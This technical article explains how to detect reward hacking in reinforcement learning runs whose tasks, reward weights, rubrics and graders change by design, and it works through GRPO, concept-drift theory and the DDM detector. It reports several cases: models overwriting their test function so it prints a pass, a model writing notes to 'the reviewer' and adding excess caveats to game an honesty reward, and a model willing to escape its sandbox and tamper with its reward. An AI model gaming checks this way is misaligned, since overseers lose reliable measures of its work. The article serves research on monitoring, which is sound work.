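# Monitoring for reward exploitation when the reward itself is meant to change

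## Why a planned change in reward is hard to tell from exploitation

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. It has become a core part of how developers train large language models, particularly for mathematics and programming. If a model can score well without doing the task, it tends to learn to do so, so developers check a run's average score for suspicious movements. But developers also deliberately change the tasks or the scoring partway through many runs, and those changes move the average score too.

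### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given a task, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer, and sampling from those probabilities produces one attempt. The developers set up a grader to score attempts, which might be unit tests for a program or a second model with a written rubric for an essay. The score is the training reward, and an attempt together with its score is a rollout. Each training step samples and scores attempts at a batch of tasks, then changes the policy's parameters to make the better-scoring attempts more probable. The next step starts from the changed policy.

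A common update rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes "better-scoring" precise. As Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, set it out, the algorithm samples a group of rollouts on the same task and gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes that rollout more probable, a negative one less. If every rollout in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

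The formula has no term for how a rollout got its reward. It also depends only on how rewards compare with each other. Doubling every reward doubles both rᵢ − μ and σ, so the advantages barely change. Developers can therefore double the average reward on the chart without changing what the policy learns.

### Exploitation

Exploitation means gaining reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. Most of the literature calls it reward hacking, a name that NIST, the US standards institute, uses for models converging on unintended solutions that bring a high reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition. Let R(x, o) be the training reward for output o on task x, and T(x, o) the true objective, which is what the developers want. Exploitation occurs when optimisation makes outputs that raise R and lower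 T more probable. R and T usually rise together early in training, then diverge as the policy moves into kinds of output that the scoring was not designed for. Nobody can compute T directly, so in practice it is replaced by a reference reward, a more trusted score that the run does not optimise.

In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on practice problems from the site LeetCode. An attempt earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if the code passed every unit test. In one version of the experiment, the models could also overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that ran those tests. Without being told to, they learned to replace it with a function that only printed a success message, which earned the full 3.5.

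A correct solution earns 3.5, the same reward as replacing the tests. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one solves the problem, one replaces the tests, and six compile but fail. The mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.30. The correct solution and the test replacement each get an advantage of +1.73, so the update strengthens them equally, while each failure gets −0.58. By the end of training, one of the two models, Phi-4-mini, exploited the tests on 99.9% of held-out problems when it had write access. Without write access, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without being able to change the tests.

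The models often tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but for about ten steps this earned them little reward because they wrote replacement tests with real checks and then failed them. The average reward rises only once an exploit works, so it is a late sign of trouble even in a run where nothing else changes.

Wu and Tang adapted their setup from *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, which gives a usable method for sorting rollouts. The method checks whether the code passes all the original tests, whether the model defined its own `run_tests()`, and, if it did, whether the code passes that version. A rollout that passes only the model's version is exploitation. The model in that experiment, Qwen3-4B, exploited the tests or tried to in 0.09% of cases before training and exploited them in about 79% afterwards. It found the loophole within roughly 80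 to 100 steps in every run. In another 14% of cases it overwrote the tests and also answered correctly. By the definition above, those cases are not exploitation because the model did the task, but they do show how common overwriting the tests had become.

The recipe works because the experimenters kept the original tests and could run them separately as a reference reward. Ordinary runs often lack a reference that good. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes the usual situation, in which the loss falls, the reward curves look healthy, and the human evaluation that would expose the problem does not run alongside training. This is more an argument about how developers build their pipelines than a measurement, but experiments support the claim about the curves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports runs on two datasets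 with a lexical bias or a bias towards self-praise. After a certain step, the training reward kept rising while the reference reward fell or levelled off, so anyone who saw only the training reward would have thought the model was still learning.

### Concept drift

Noticing that a stream of data has changed is an old problem, and the field of data-stream mining has a large stock of methods for it. The field's central term is concept drift, a change over time in the process that generates the data. In the definition that Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, give, each observation pairs some inputs X with a target y that a model has to predict, such as sensor readings from a chemical plant and the quality of the product. Drift has occurred between times t₀ and t₁ if the joint distribution differs for some X:

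p(X, y) at t₀ ≠ p(X, y) at t₁

The joint distribution is the product of p(X), how often each input occurs, and p(y | X), how the target depends on the input. A change in p(X) alone is virtual drift. A change in p(y | X) is real drift, whether or not p(X) also changes. Gama and colleagues give the example of someone who reads property news while looking for an apartment. If the news site gets a new editor, the style of the articles changes but the same subjects stay relevant, so the drift is virtual. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, different articles become relevant even if the mix of articles stays the same, so the drift is real. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that p(X) and p(y | X) often change together in practice.

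Drift also has a shape in time:

- **Abrupt:** one process replaces another at once, as when a plant swaps in a sensor with a different calibration.
- **Incremental:** the process passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out.
- **Gradual:** the stream alternates between old and new for a while before the new one takes over.
- **Recurring:** an earlier state comes back, as fashions do.

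A single odd observation is an outlier and does not count as drift.

All of this carries over to a training run, with one awkward result. At step t the expected training reward is

J(t) = Σₓ pₜ(x) Σₒ πₜ(o | x) Rₜ(x, o)

Here pₜ(x) is the share of task x in the mix, which is set by the curriculum (the rule for which tasks the run trains on, and when). The policy πₜ(o | x) is the probability of output o on that task, and Rₜ is the current reward version, one fixed state of the scoring rule. If the monitor treats the task as the input and the reward as the target, a new reward version, honest learning and exploitation can all change the relation between the two, so all three count as real drift. If it treats the task and the output together as the input, only a new reward version is real drift. Learning and exploitation both count as virtual drift, because the policy is producing different outputs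 under an unchanged scoring rule. The distinction between real and virtual drift therefore doesn't separate exploitation from learning in either case. The pattern of drift over time is not much better as a guide, since a working exploit and a planned change can each spread through a run quickly or slowly.

A more basic mismatch is that most definitions treat drift as unforeseen. Lu and colleagues define it as "unforeseeable changes" in the distribution of the data. Gama and colleagues call this the general assumption of the field; they allow that some changes are known ahead of time, and add that solutions for the general case cover these too. That is reasonable for keeping a predictive model accurate, because the model has to adapt to a change in demand whether or not someone predicted it. But a monitor for exploitation should not raise an alarm at a change the developers made themselves,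 and a detector that responds well to any change will respond to that one. The policy in a training run also changes at every step by design, so the stream drifts under the formal definition even when nothing is wrong.

### Four causes of the same jump

The average reward, J(t), can change for four reasons: a new reward version, a new task mix, real learning, or exploitation. The last two are both changes in the policy.

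A hypothetical run shows why it is hard to tell from the average reward whether a planned change or exploitation is the cause of a rise. Suppose the run uses Wu and Tang's scoring, 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, and all the code compiles. The policy solves 10% of hard problems and 60% of easy ones. Easy problems make up a fifth of the mix, so it solves 20% of problems overall. The log records one average for every 20 steps. The first ten entries are 1.1, and the eleventh is 1.7.

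| Cause of the jump | What changed | Rollouts that solve the task | Rollouts that get the test bonus | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the jump) | Nothing | 20% | 20% | 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 |
| New reward version | The bonus for passing goes from 3 to 6 | 20% | 20% | 0.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.7 |
| New task mix | Easy problems go from 20% to 60% of the mix | 40% | 40% | 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.7 |
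| Real learning | The policy solves twice as many problems | 40% | 40% | 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.7 |
| Exploitation | The policy rewrites the tests in 35% of rollouts | 5% | 40% | 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.7 |

The individual scores would reveal only the new reward version, because some rollouts would now score 6.5. In the other three cases, 40% of rollouts score 3.5 and the rest score 0.5, so the distributions are identical and no statistical test on the scores could separate them. Splitting the record by task type would reveal the new task mix, because the success rates on hard and easy problems would each be unchanged. Learning and exploitation could still look the same within each type, and telling them apart would require something like the original tests.

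Bajaj calls a failure to notice a problem incidental if an available signal would have revealed it but nobody was monitoring that signal, and structural if no function of the available signals could have revealed it. In this example, confusing learning with exploitation is a structural failure for a monitor that has only the scores.

Changing the tasks can immediately raise the success rate more than hundreds of training steps do. Zhu and Han took 147 competition problems that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had failed in all 64 attempts, and gave it increasing portions of a stronger model's worked solution as a hint, without changing its parameters. With no hint, the model solved 2.2% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. With a quarter of the solution it solved 34.0%, with half 53.6%, and with all of it 85.4%. By comparison, ordinary GRPO training took 300 to 400 steps to raise the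 figure without hints to about 24%, where it levelled off. A change in the tasks can also hide improvement. If a curriculum withdraws hints as the policy improves, the average reward can stay flat or fall even though training is going well.

### Two errors to avoid

A monitor on such a run can raise a false alarm at a planned change, or it can miss exploitation that begins during one. It can miss exploitation even when there is no jump in reward to attribute to the planned change. Suppose the curriculum in the invented run drops the easy problems. The policy now solves 10% of its tasks, and the average reward should fall to 0.8. If the policy also starts rewriting the tests in another 10% of rollouts, 20% still get the bonus, so the average stays at 1.1 even though half of the apparent successes are fake.

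False alarms do less harm than missed exploits, up to a point. Someone has to check each alarm, and a team that gets one at every planned change will probably stop reading them. A missed exploit does more harm the longer it continues, because successful cheating during training reinforces the behaviour, as Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. Switching the monitor off for 50 steps around every planned change would remove the false alarms but make missed exploits more likely, since Wu and Tang's models had a working exploit about 25 steps into training.

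A planned change can also introduce the flaw. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case. The company had added a reward to give ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality, and that reward favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The habit spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary bugs, where a sudden jump in some measurement points engineers to the change responsible. The creature words became common too gradually for that, and the company started checking the model's verbal tics because users complained about its manner. Staff traced the cause by comparing training outputs on the same task with and without the creature words and checking which reward preferred the outputs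 that had them. By then the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training.

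## How training runs change their own tasks and scoring

Developers change a run partway through because tasks and scoring rules that suit a weak policy often stop suiting a stronger one. In GRPO, a group of rollouts that all get the same reward provides no training signal. With groups of eight and pass-or-fail scoring, this happens 43% of the time on a task the policy solves once in ten attempts, and less than 1% of the time on a task it solves half the time. The signal disappears again once the policy solves the task almost every time. Scoring rules can also stop being useful. A bonus for correct formatting helps until every answer is correctly formatted, after which it only adds a constant to the reward.

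Developers know before a run starts when a fixed schedule will make each change, because it depends only on the step number. They can't know this for an adaptive schedule, which depends on the policy's own results. The table lists the main planned changes and how each should affect the training reward if the policy stays the same. These effects follow from the scoring rules, but in a real run, learning and noise also affect the reward.

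| Planned change | What the developers alter | Trigger | Mean reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard ordering | Task mix | Step number, or a success rate passing a threshold | Step down; a sawtooth if the policy recovers between changes | Largest when half the rollouts pass |
| Prioritized replay | Task mix | Recent results on each task | Pulled towards a middling success rate | Stays high |
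| Fading bonus | Weight of one reward term | Usually the step number | Downward slope | Usually falls |
| Adaptive length penalty | Weight of one reward term | Accuracy | Falls as the weight rises, rises as it falls | Usually moves with the weight |
| Rewritten rubrics | Grading criteria | New rollouts | Small, frequent drops | Kept up if the system selects criteria that divide the rollouts |
| Retrained reward model | The whole scoring function | A new round of human comparisons | Step in either direction | Either direction |
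| Repaired grader | Grader code, or the task itself | Discovery of an exploit | Step down | Depends on the pass rate before and after |

### Harder tasks and replayed tasks

In the same invented run, passing earns a bonus of 3, and the policy solves 60% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. If the curriculum cuts the easy share from 80% of the mix to 20%, the pass rate immediately falls from 50% to 20% and the average reward from 2.0 to 1.1. Cutting the share slightly at every step would spread the same fall over many steps. If the curriculum makes several large cuts and the policy improves between them, the average drops at each cut and climbs in between.

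The variance can sometimes show that the scoring has changed. If passing adds a bonus b and a share q of rollouts pass, the variance is b²q(1 − q), which goes from 2.25 to 1.44 in this example. A change in the task mix can't raise it above b²/4, or 2.25. Doubling the bonus at the same pass rate would quadruple the variance from 1.44 to 5.76, which only a change in the scoring could produce.

An adaptive curriculum might move to harder problems whenever the pass rate reaches 70%. The average still rises and drops in a sawtooth pattern, but the timing of the drops now depends on the policy's performance. If a rule instead adjusts the difficulty continuously to hold the pass rate at 50%, the average stays flat and progress shows only in the record of task difficulty. An exploit that raised the pass rate would also push the difficulty up, just as real progress would.

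Prioritized level replay, developed for video games with randomly generated levels, chooses tasks by an estimate of how much the policy can still learn from them. The algorithm scores each level, usually by the average gap between the reward the policy got and the reward it had predicted, and replays high-scoring levels more often. It reserves some replays for levels it has not visited lately, because their scores may be out of date. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the policy correctly predicts a success rate of p, the average gap is 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The mix therefore drifts towards tasks on which the policy gets the reward about half the time, whether by solving them or by using an exploit.

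### Bonuses that fade on a timetable

Researchers call it annealing when the weight of a reward term shrinks gradually over a run. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) gives a simple example from training on problems with checkable answers. Every correct answer earns 1, and a correct answer that also falls within a defined region of expert-like behaviour earns a bonus:

R(t) = 1[correct] + α(1 − t/T) · 1[correct and expert-like]

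Each bracketed term equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Here t is the training step, T is the length of the schedule, and α was 1 in the experiments. The bonus encourages the policy to imitate an expert early in training without relying on the expert permanently.

Suppose the policy gets half its answers right and 30% of all its answers earn the bonus. The average reward starts at 0.8 and falls in a straight line to 0.5, while the variance falls from 0.76 to 0.25. The slope of the average reward is −αq/T, where q is the share of rollouts that earn the bonus. The developers set α and T in advance, but q depends on the policy. So even with a fixed schedule, a monitor can work out the expected slope only if the log records q.

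Developers sometimes phase out a bonus because they expect the policy to exploit it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that every extra reward term gives the policy something new to exploit. Kimi K2.5, in which an orchestrator model assigns parts of a task to sub-agents, was trained with bonuses that were later phased out. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes two bonuses in the orchestrator's reward, one for finishing faster than a single agent would and one for getting every sub-agent to finish. The bonuses help the orchestrator discover how to run work in parallel early in training, and their weights fall to zero by the end. If they stayed, the orchestrator could collect them by creating sub-agents that the task did not need. This account relies on the company's public description, which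 is not detailed enough to reproduce the training.

Other fixed schedules change the reward in stages. For planning tasks with many constraints, *Planner-R1* (2025) describes a reward that first gives credit for the fraction of constraints a plan satisfies, then only for satisfying a whole category, and finally only for satisfying every constraint. A plan that meets seven of eight constraints in a category scores 0.875 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so the average reward can drop sharply at the switch.

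*Train Long, Think Short* (2025) describes a similar staircase for the length of a model's reasoning. The token budget at step t is

B(t) = max(1, B₀ · γ^⌊t/T⌋)

where B₀ is the starting budget, γ is a factor between 0 and 1, and T is here the number of steps between cuts. With γ = 0.5 and T = 100, a budget of 800 tokens would fall to 400 at step 100 and 200 at step 200. Answers that fitted the old budget overrun the new one, so the length part of the reward should drop at each cut and recover as the policy learns to write less.

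Logging response length alongside the reward helps, because a length term can greatly affect what the policy writes. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three reward designs in separate runs. With plain GRPO on the final answer, responses shrank almost to nothing. With a reward for the reasoning but no length penalty, they grew until training became unstable. With both the reasoning reward and a length penalty, their length held steady. None of these runs switched a term off partway through, but the results suggest that doing so could start a drift in length that continues long after the sudden change in reward.

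### Weights that follow the policy's results

A fixed length penalty is hard to set, because a large one eventually makes the model give short, wrong answers and a small one does little. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, let accuracy set the penalty. An answer's reward is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, minus λ times its length in tokens, and λ changes after every step:

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η(accₜ − acc_ref))

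Here accₜ is the accuracy on the current batch and acc_ref is the starting model's accuracy, estimated at 0.62. The initial λ and the adjustment rate η were both 0.001. The penalty grows while the policy's accuracy is above acc_ref and shrinks when it falls below.

In the run on mathematics problems, λ rose until about step 50, fell to zero by about step 100 and then stayed close to zero. Responses shrank from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000, and accuracy was less than 0.04 below the base model's. With a fixed penalty, both accuracy and response length collapsed at around step 100.

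With those numbers, the average reward rises by about five points even though the policy becomes slightly worse at mathematics. At the start, a 5,000-token response loses 5 points for its length, so the average reward is about −4.4. Once λ is zero, the average reward equals the accuracy, which is somewhere near 0.6. The sources of variance in the reward also change. Early on, an extra 1,000 tokens lowers the reward as much as a wrong answer does, but later the length has no effect.

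The path of λ over training also depends on the adjustment rate, η. At η = 0.0001, λ fell too slowly and the model collapsed. At η = 0.01, λ repeatedly jumped up and fell back to zero, because each batch had only 64 problems and the accuracy estimate was noisy. A monitor would also see those jumps in the training reward.

An adaptive rule can also respond to exploitation in a way that lowers the average reward. Suppose the per-token penalty λ is zero, responses average 2,000 tokens, and the policy finds a trick that makes the grader accept wrong answers, which raises measured accuracy from 0.62 to 0.82. The average reward rises by 0.2. The rule then raises λ by 0.0002, which lowers the average reward by 0.4 at the next step, and it keeps raising λ while the trick works. The average reward therefore falls soon after the exploit appears, at least until the policy shortens its responses. Su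 and Cardie did not test this, but it follows from the update rule. A monitor that checks only for rises in reward could miss the exploit.

Some adaptive rules act on parts of a batch. In *When to Continue Thinking* (2025), the length penalty stays off until accuracy within a group of rollouts reaches a threshold, then grows with accuracy. Two tasks in the same training step can therefore have different penalties, and the penalty doesn't start for all tasks at the same point in training. *LaGEA* (2025), on robotic manipulation, describes a bonus that applies only to failed attempts and fades as the success rate rises. As the policy improves, the bonus contributes less to the total reward because fewer attempts qualify and each receives a smaller bonus.

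Other systems base the trigger on a separate evaluation. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, kept a main reward on throughout training and added six auxiliary rewards one at a time, for things like valid formatting and citing statutes that exist. They regularly tested the policy on held-out problems. Let B(τ) be the best held-out score since the current auxiliary reward came on, as of evaluation τ. The system retires that reward when

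B(τ) − B(τ − H) < ε

which means that the best score has improved by less than ε over the last H evaluations. It then restores the policy, the optimiser and the step counter to the best checkpoint from that period, and turns on the next auxiliary reward. On a Chinese legal benchmark, this stage raised the score of their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.767 to 0.779.

This trigger uses held-out problems, so it is harder to set off by accident than Su and Cardie's, which uses training accuracy to save computation. But held-out problems don't help if the policy can exploit their grader too. The rollback also moves the step counter back, so some step numbers appear in the log twice, under different reward versions. A detector that sorted the data by step would mix the two histories.

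### Rubrics rewritten during training

Developers often score essays and research reports with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model checks one by one. A rubric written before training can't cover everything the policy will learn to do, including new ways to get high scores from the judge, so some systems write new criteria during the run.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long answers with citations. Before training, a language model wrote a set of permanent criteria for each question, using search results. At each training step, the policy produced eight answers to a question, and another model read them alongside the existing criteria and proposed new ones. Some of these rewarded strengths that the rubric had missed. Others penalised faults, such as copying text word for word from sources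 to improve the citation score. The new criteria counted towards the reward immediately. Afterwards, the system updated its list of active criteria:

Aₜ₊₁ = the top 5 by s(c) among criteria c in Aₜ ∪ Nₜ with s(c) > 0

Aₜ is the old list, Nₜ is the set of new criteria, and s(c) is the standard deviation of the eight answers' scores on criterion c. A criterion that every answer meets has a standard deviation of zero, so the system drops it.

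This selection rule partly hides improvement. Suppose a question has four permanent criteria and one active one, all with equal weight, and every answer meets all five. The average score is 1.0. The system drops the active criterion and, the next time the question comes up, adds one that half the answers meet. Answers of the same quality now average 0.9. If the judge scores each criterion as 0 or 1, the standard deviation is largest when half the answers meet it, so the rule favours such criteria. The run went through its questions about 14 times, and a question's criteria could change each time.

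The trained model averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Most of that gain did not depend on rewriting the rubric. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the permanent criteria, average performance was at most 2 points lower, although the gap grew as training continued. In a small experiment, the team trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, and some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. As the criteria evolved, the system began to penalise irrelevant code, which then became less common.

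The main run also changed in other ways. The team turned off a separate reward for citations after step 650, because it had converged and the checks were slowing training down. In a comparison from there to step 1,300, the model without the citation reward did slightly better, averaging 61.2 against 60.6. But citation quality later declined, and the team turned the reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000. The project also ran out of search credits several times, which made the reward and response length drop and the number of tool calls rise as the model retried failed searches. The reward also jumped sharply around step 2,000, after a restart. The model generally kept improving despite these disruptions. Anyone checking the reward curve for exploitation would have had to rule out both the planned changes and the accidents as explanations.

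*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that starts with rubrics written by people. At each step, it pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a comparison policy, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. A language model turns the differences within each pair into new criteria, and a second pass removes duplicates, leaving about eight criteria. The system scores the batch on both these and the human-written criteria, then starts a new list of generated criteria at the next step.

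The formal argument for adding criteria assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric lacks. The error in the training gradient is then at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding one of them lowers this limit. The argument also assumes that the new criterion belongs to the true reward and has the right weight, which a language model cannot guarantee.

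With the previous policy as the comparison, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 46.4% with the human rubrics alone to 55.0%. After a correction for response length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the raw gain. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Rezaei and colleagues tracked progress on a fixed evaluation set that used only human-written criteria, so rewriting the rubrics could not directly change its scores as it could the training reward.

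### Retrained reward models

When people's preferences are the target, developers often train a separate reward model to predict them. As Wang and colleagues describe it, annotators compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

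where r_A and r_B are the scores. The policy then trains against those scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Because the policy eventually moves beyond the kinds of answer in the comparison data, developers may collect comparisons of its new answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Each round replaces the entire scoring function.

The formula predicts a choice between two outputs using only the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choice as scores of 12 and 11, so the comparisons do not determine the zero point, and it can move when developers retrain the reward model. The average reward might then jump by ten points only because the zero point moved, which does not matter to training. It might also fall because the new model has stopped overrating an exploit. Developers cannot tell which happened from the average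 alone unless they score a set of old outputs with both models.

Some methods don't train the reward model in separate rounds. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* mentions Cooper, which trains the policy and the reward model together to avoid relying on a fixed scoring function. The reward scale can then shift a little at every step, which would look more like a gradual change than a sudden jump. Retraining the reward model doesn't necessarily remove exploits. Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots. The reward would then keep rising across rounds, with no drop to reveal the exploit.

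### Repaired graders

When developers find an exploit during a run, they can fix the grader, remove the task until they have fixed it, or go back to an earlier checkpoint. In the invented run, the exploiting policy averaged 1.7 but solved only 5% of problems. If the developers make the test file read-only, the same policy averages 0.65, well below its average of 1.1 from before it learned the exploit, so a successful repair can look like a collapse. The average may then climb because the policy relearns the task or learns another exploit. Going back to a checkpoint changes the policy as well as the scoring, so the average can return to roughly its earlier level without a visible collapse.

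Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Staff went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits and changed the training environments (the tasks and their tools and graders).

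By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide on each environment the automated review flagged, and exploits and misconfigurations began "outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". The company gives no monthly counts of either, so the trend is its own judgement. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in the production mix for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Each one also had to be recertified before it could enter another training run.

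The new process still let some flaws through. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left bad environments in training for longer. To study the effects of such environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, that model was willing to break out of its sandbox and tamper with its own reward function. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave as much in the same cybersecurity simulations. In a follow-up, Anthropic wrote that reducing exploitation in training becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove the environments responsible.

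## DDM and cumulative sum tests on a reward signal

The simplest drift detectors read one number per observation and keep a running summary, so developers could attach one to a training log without changing the run. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), reads a stream of right and wrong predictions and raises an alarm when the error rate rises. Cumulative sum tests, which date from E. S. Page's 1954 work on inspection schemes, read any numerical stream and can raise an alarm at a rise or a fall. The direction matters because exploitation makes the recorded results look better.

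### How DDM works

DDM runs alongside a classifier that receives examples one at a time, predicts each label, and then learns whether it was right. After i examples, let pᵢ be the share it got wrong. The standard deviation of that share is

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, and calls them p_min and s_min. After each new example it checks two conditions:

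- **Warning:** pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2s_min
- **Drift:** pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3s_min

If the error reaches the warning level at one example and the drift level at a later one, DDM marks the warning as the start of a new process. It discards the old classifier and trains a new one on the examples since the warning. If the error falls back before reaching the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the classifier.

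The rule relies on a result from learning theory that a learner's error should fall as it gets more examples from a fixed distribution. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) explains that detectors of this kind therefore treat a significant rise in error as a sign of drift. DDM has no alarm for a fall in error, because that is expected when the distribution has not changed.

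Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams with three kinds of learner. On the STAGGER stream, where the labelling rule changes abruptly, DDM cut a neural network's final error from 35.1% to 0.2%. On CIRCLES, where the rule changes gradually, it cut a decision tree's error from 20.5% to 10.9%, but a neural network's error only fell from 23.3% to 22.5%.

They also used electricity prices from New South Wales, where nobody knew whether or when drift occurred. A decision tree trained on all the earlier data got 18.7% of the last day's price movements wrong. Trained only on the examples that DDM selected, it got 10.4% wrong. The team then tried 134 different training periods, using the test answers to pick the best, and could not beat 10.4%. On ADULT, a set of census records from a single point in time, DDM never raised an alarm. This is encouraging but weak evidence about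 false alarms, because it comes from one stable dataset and one learner. The electricity error rates show how useful the retraining was, so they are only indirect evidence about the alarms themselves.

### DDM on passes and failures

In a training run, DDM can count a rollout that fails its tests as a wrong prediction. Suppose the policy fails 20% of its first 400 rollouts. Then s is 0.02, the warning line is 0.24 and the drift line is 0.26. If the failure rate rises to 40%, the warning comes after about 46 more rollouts and the alarm after about 103, going by expected counts. By then the running failure rate has reached only 0.241, and sᵢ adds the 0.019 needed to reach the drift line. The alarm therefore needs the running failure rate to rise by about two standard deviations, although the formula sets the drift line at three.

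Now suppose the policy finds an exploit and the recorded failure rate drops to 5%. As the running rate falls, DDM keeps storing lower minimums and never raises an alarm. After 1,600 rollouts at 5%, the running rate is 8% and the drift line has dropped from 0.26 to about 0.098.

If the developers then repair the grader and failures return to 20%, DDM raises an alarm after about 224 rollouts, even though it treated that failure rate as normal at the start. The policy may also have become worse at the task, as Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini did when it learned to replace the tests. If the policy fails 95% of the time after the repair, the alarm comes after about 28 rollouts. In both cases, DDM raises an alarm after the repair but not after the exploit, so someone who trusted the alarm would look for a fault in the repair. This sequence is inferred from DDM's rules, not observed in a training run.

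An easy stretch in a curriculum would have a similar effect. The low failure rate would pull the stored minimum down, and the return to harder tasks would set off the alarm. Some planned changes would not affect DDM. Doubling the bonus for passing, for example, doesn't change which attempts pass, at least until the policy responds to the new incentive.

After an alarm, DDM starts again with a new baseline. That makes sense for a classifier that has to adapt to new conditions. But if an exploit begins during a planned change that sets off the alarm, the new baseline will include the exploit.

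DDM also reacts more slowly as its baseline gets longer, because pᵢ averages over all rollouts since the last restart. With 4,000 rollouts at 20% failure instead of 400, a rise to 40% takes about 272 rollouts to detect. With 40,000, it takes about 820, which is still less than two training steps if each step scores 512 rollouts. After the same 40,000 rollouts, a smaller rise from 20% to 22% would take much longer to detect, about 10,700 rollouts or 21 steps.

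A later version of DDM, the Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM), discards older observations during long stable periods. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe it as better than DDM in most scenarios, especially for gradual drift. But in their comparison of five related detectors, which did not include DDM, RDDM did worst on abrupt changes when paired with a decision tree designed for streams. ADWIN, another successor, adjusts how much old data it keeps based on changes in the data.

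### False alarms and grouped rollouts

Developers can't work out from DDM's thresholds how often to expect a false alarm, so they can't judge how seriously to take one. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, make this complaint about most drift detectors. A detector that averages one false alarm every 100 observations could raise five in 500 observations without any drift.

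Their own detector compares an average of the errors, weighted towards the newest, with the average since the start. It adjusts its threshold as the estimated error rate changes, to keep the expected number of observations between false alarms constant. One setting they provide gives a false alarm every 1,000 observations on average. In a run with 512 rollouts per step, that would be about one every two steps if each rollout counted as an observation, so developers would need a much stricter threshold or would have to give the detector one number per step.

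The formula for sᵢ also assumes that the observations are independent. In GRPO, several rollouts share a task, and they tend to pass or fail together because some tasks are harder than others. With the invented run's original task mix and groups of eight, the true standard deviation of the pass rate is about 1.66 times sᵢ. A rise of two sᵢ is therefore only about 1.2 standard deviations, so DDM would raise more false alarms than its thresholds suggest. Averaging each group into one number would deal with the dependence within groups, but the formula for sᵢ would no longer be valid, because it applies only to pass/fail observations.

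### EDDM

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) is a variant for gradual change. It measures the distance between one error and the next, counted in observations. Let p′ be the average distance so far and s′ its standard deviation. EDDM stores the largest value that p′ + 2s′ has reached and calculates

(p′ + 2s′) / (p′_max + 2s′_max)

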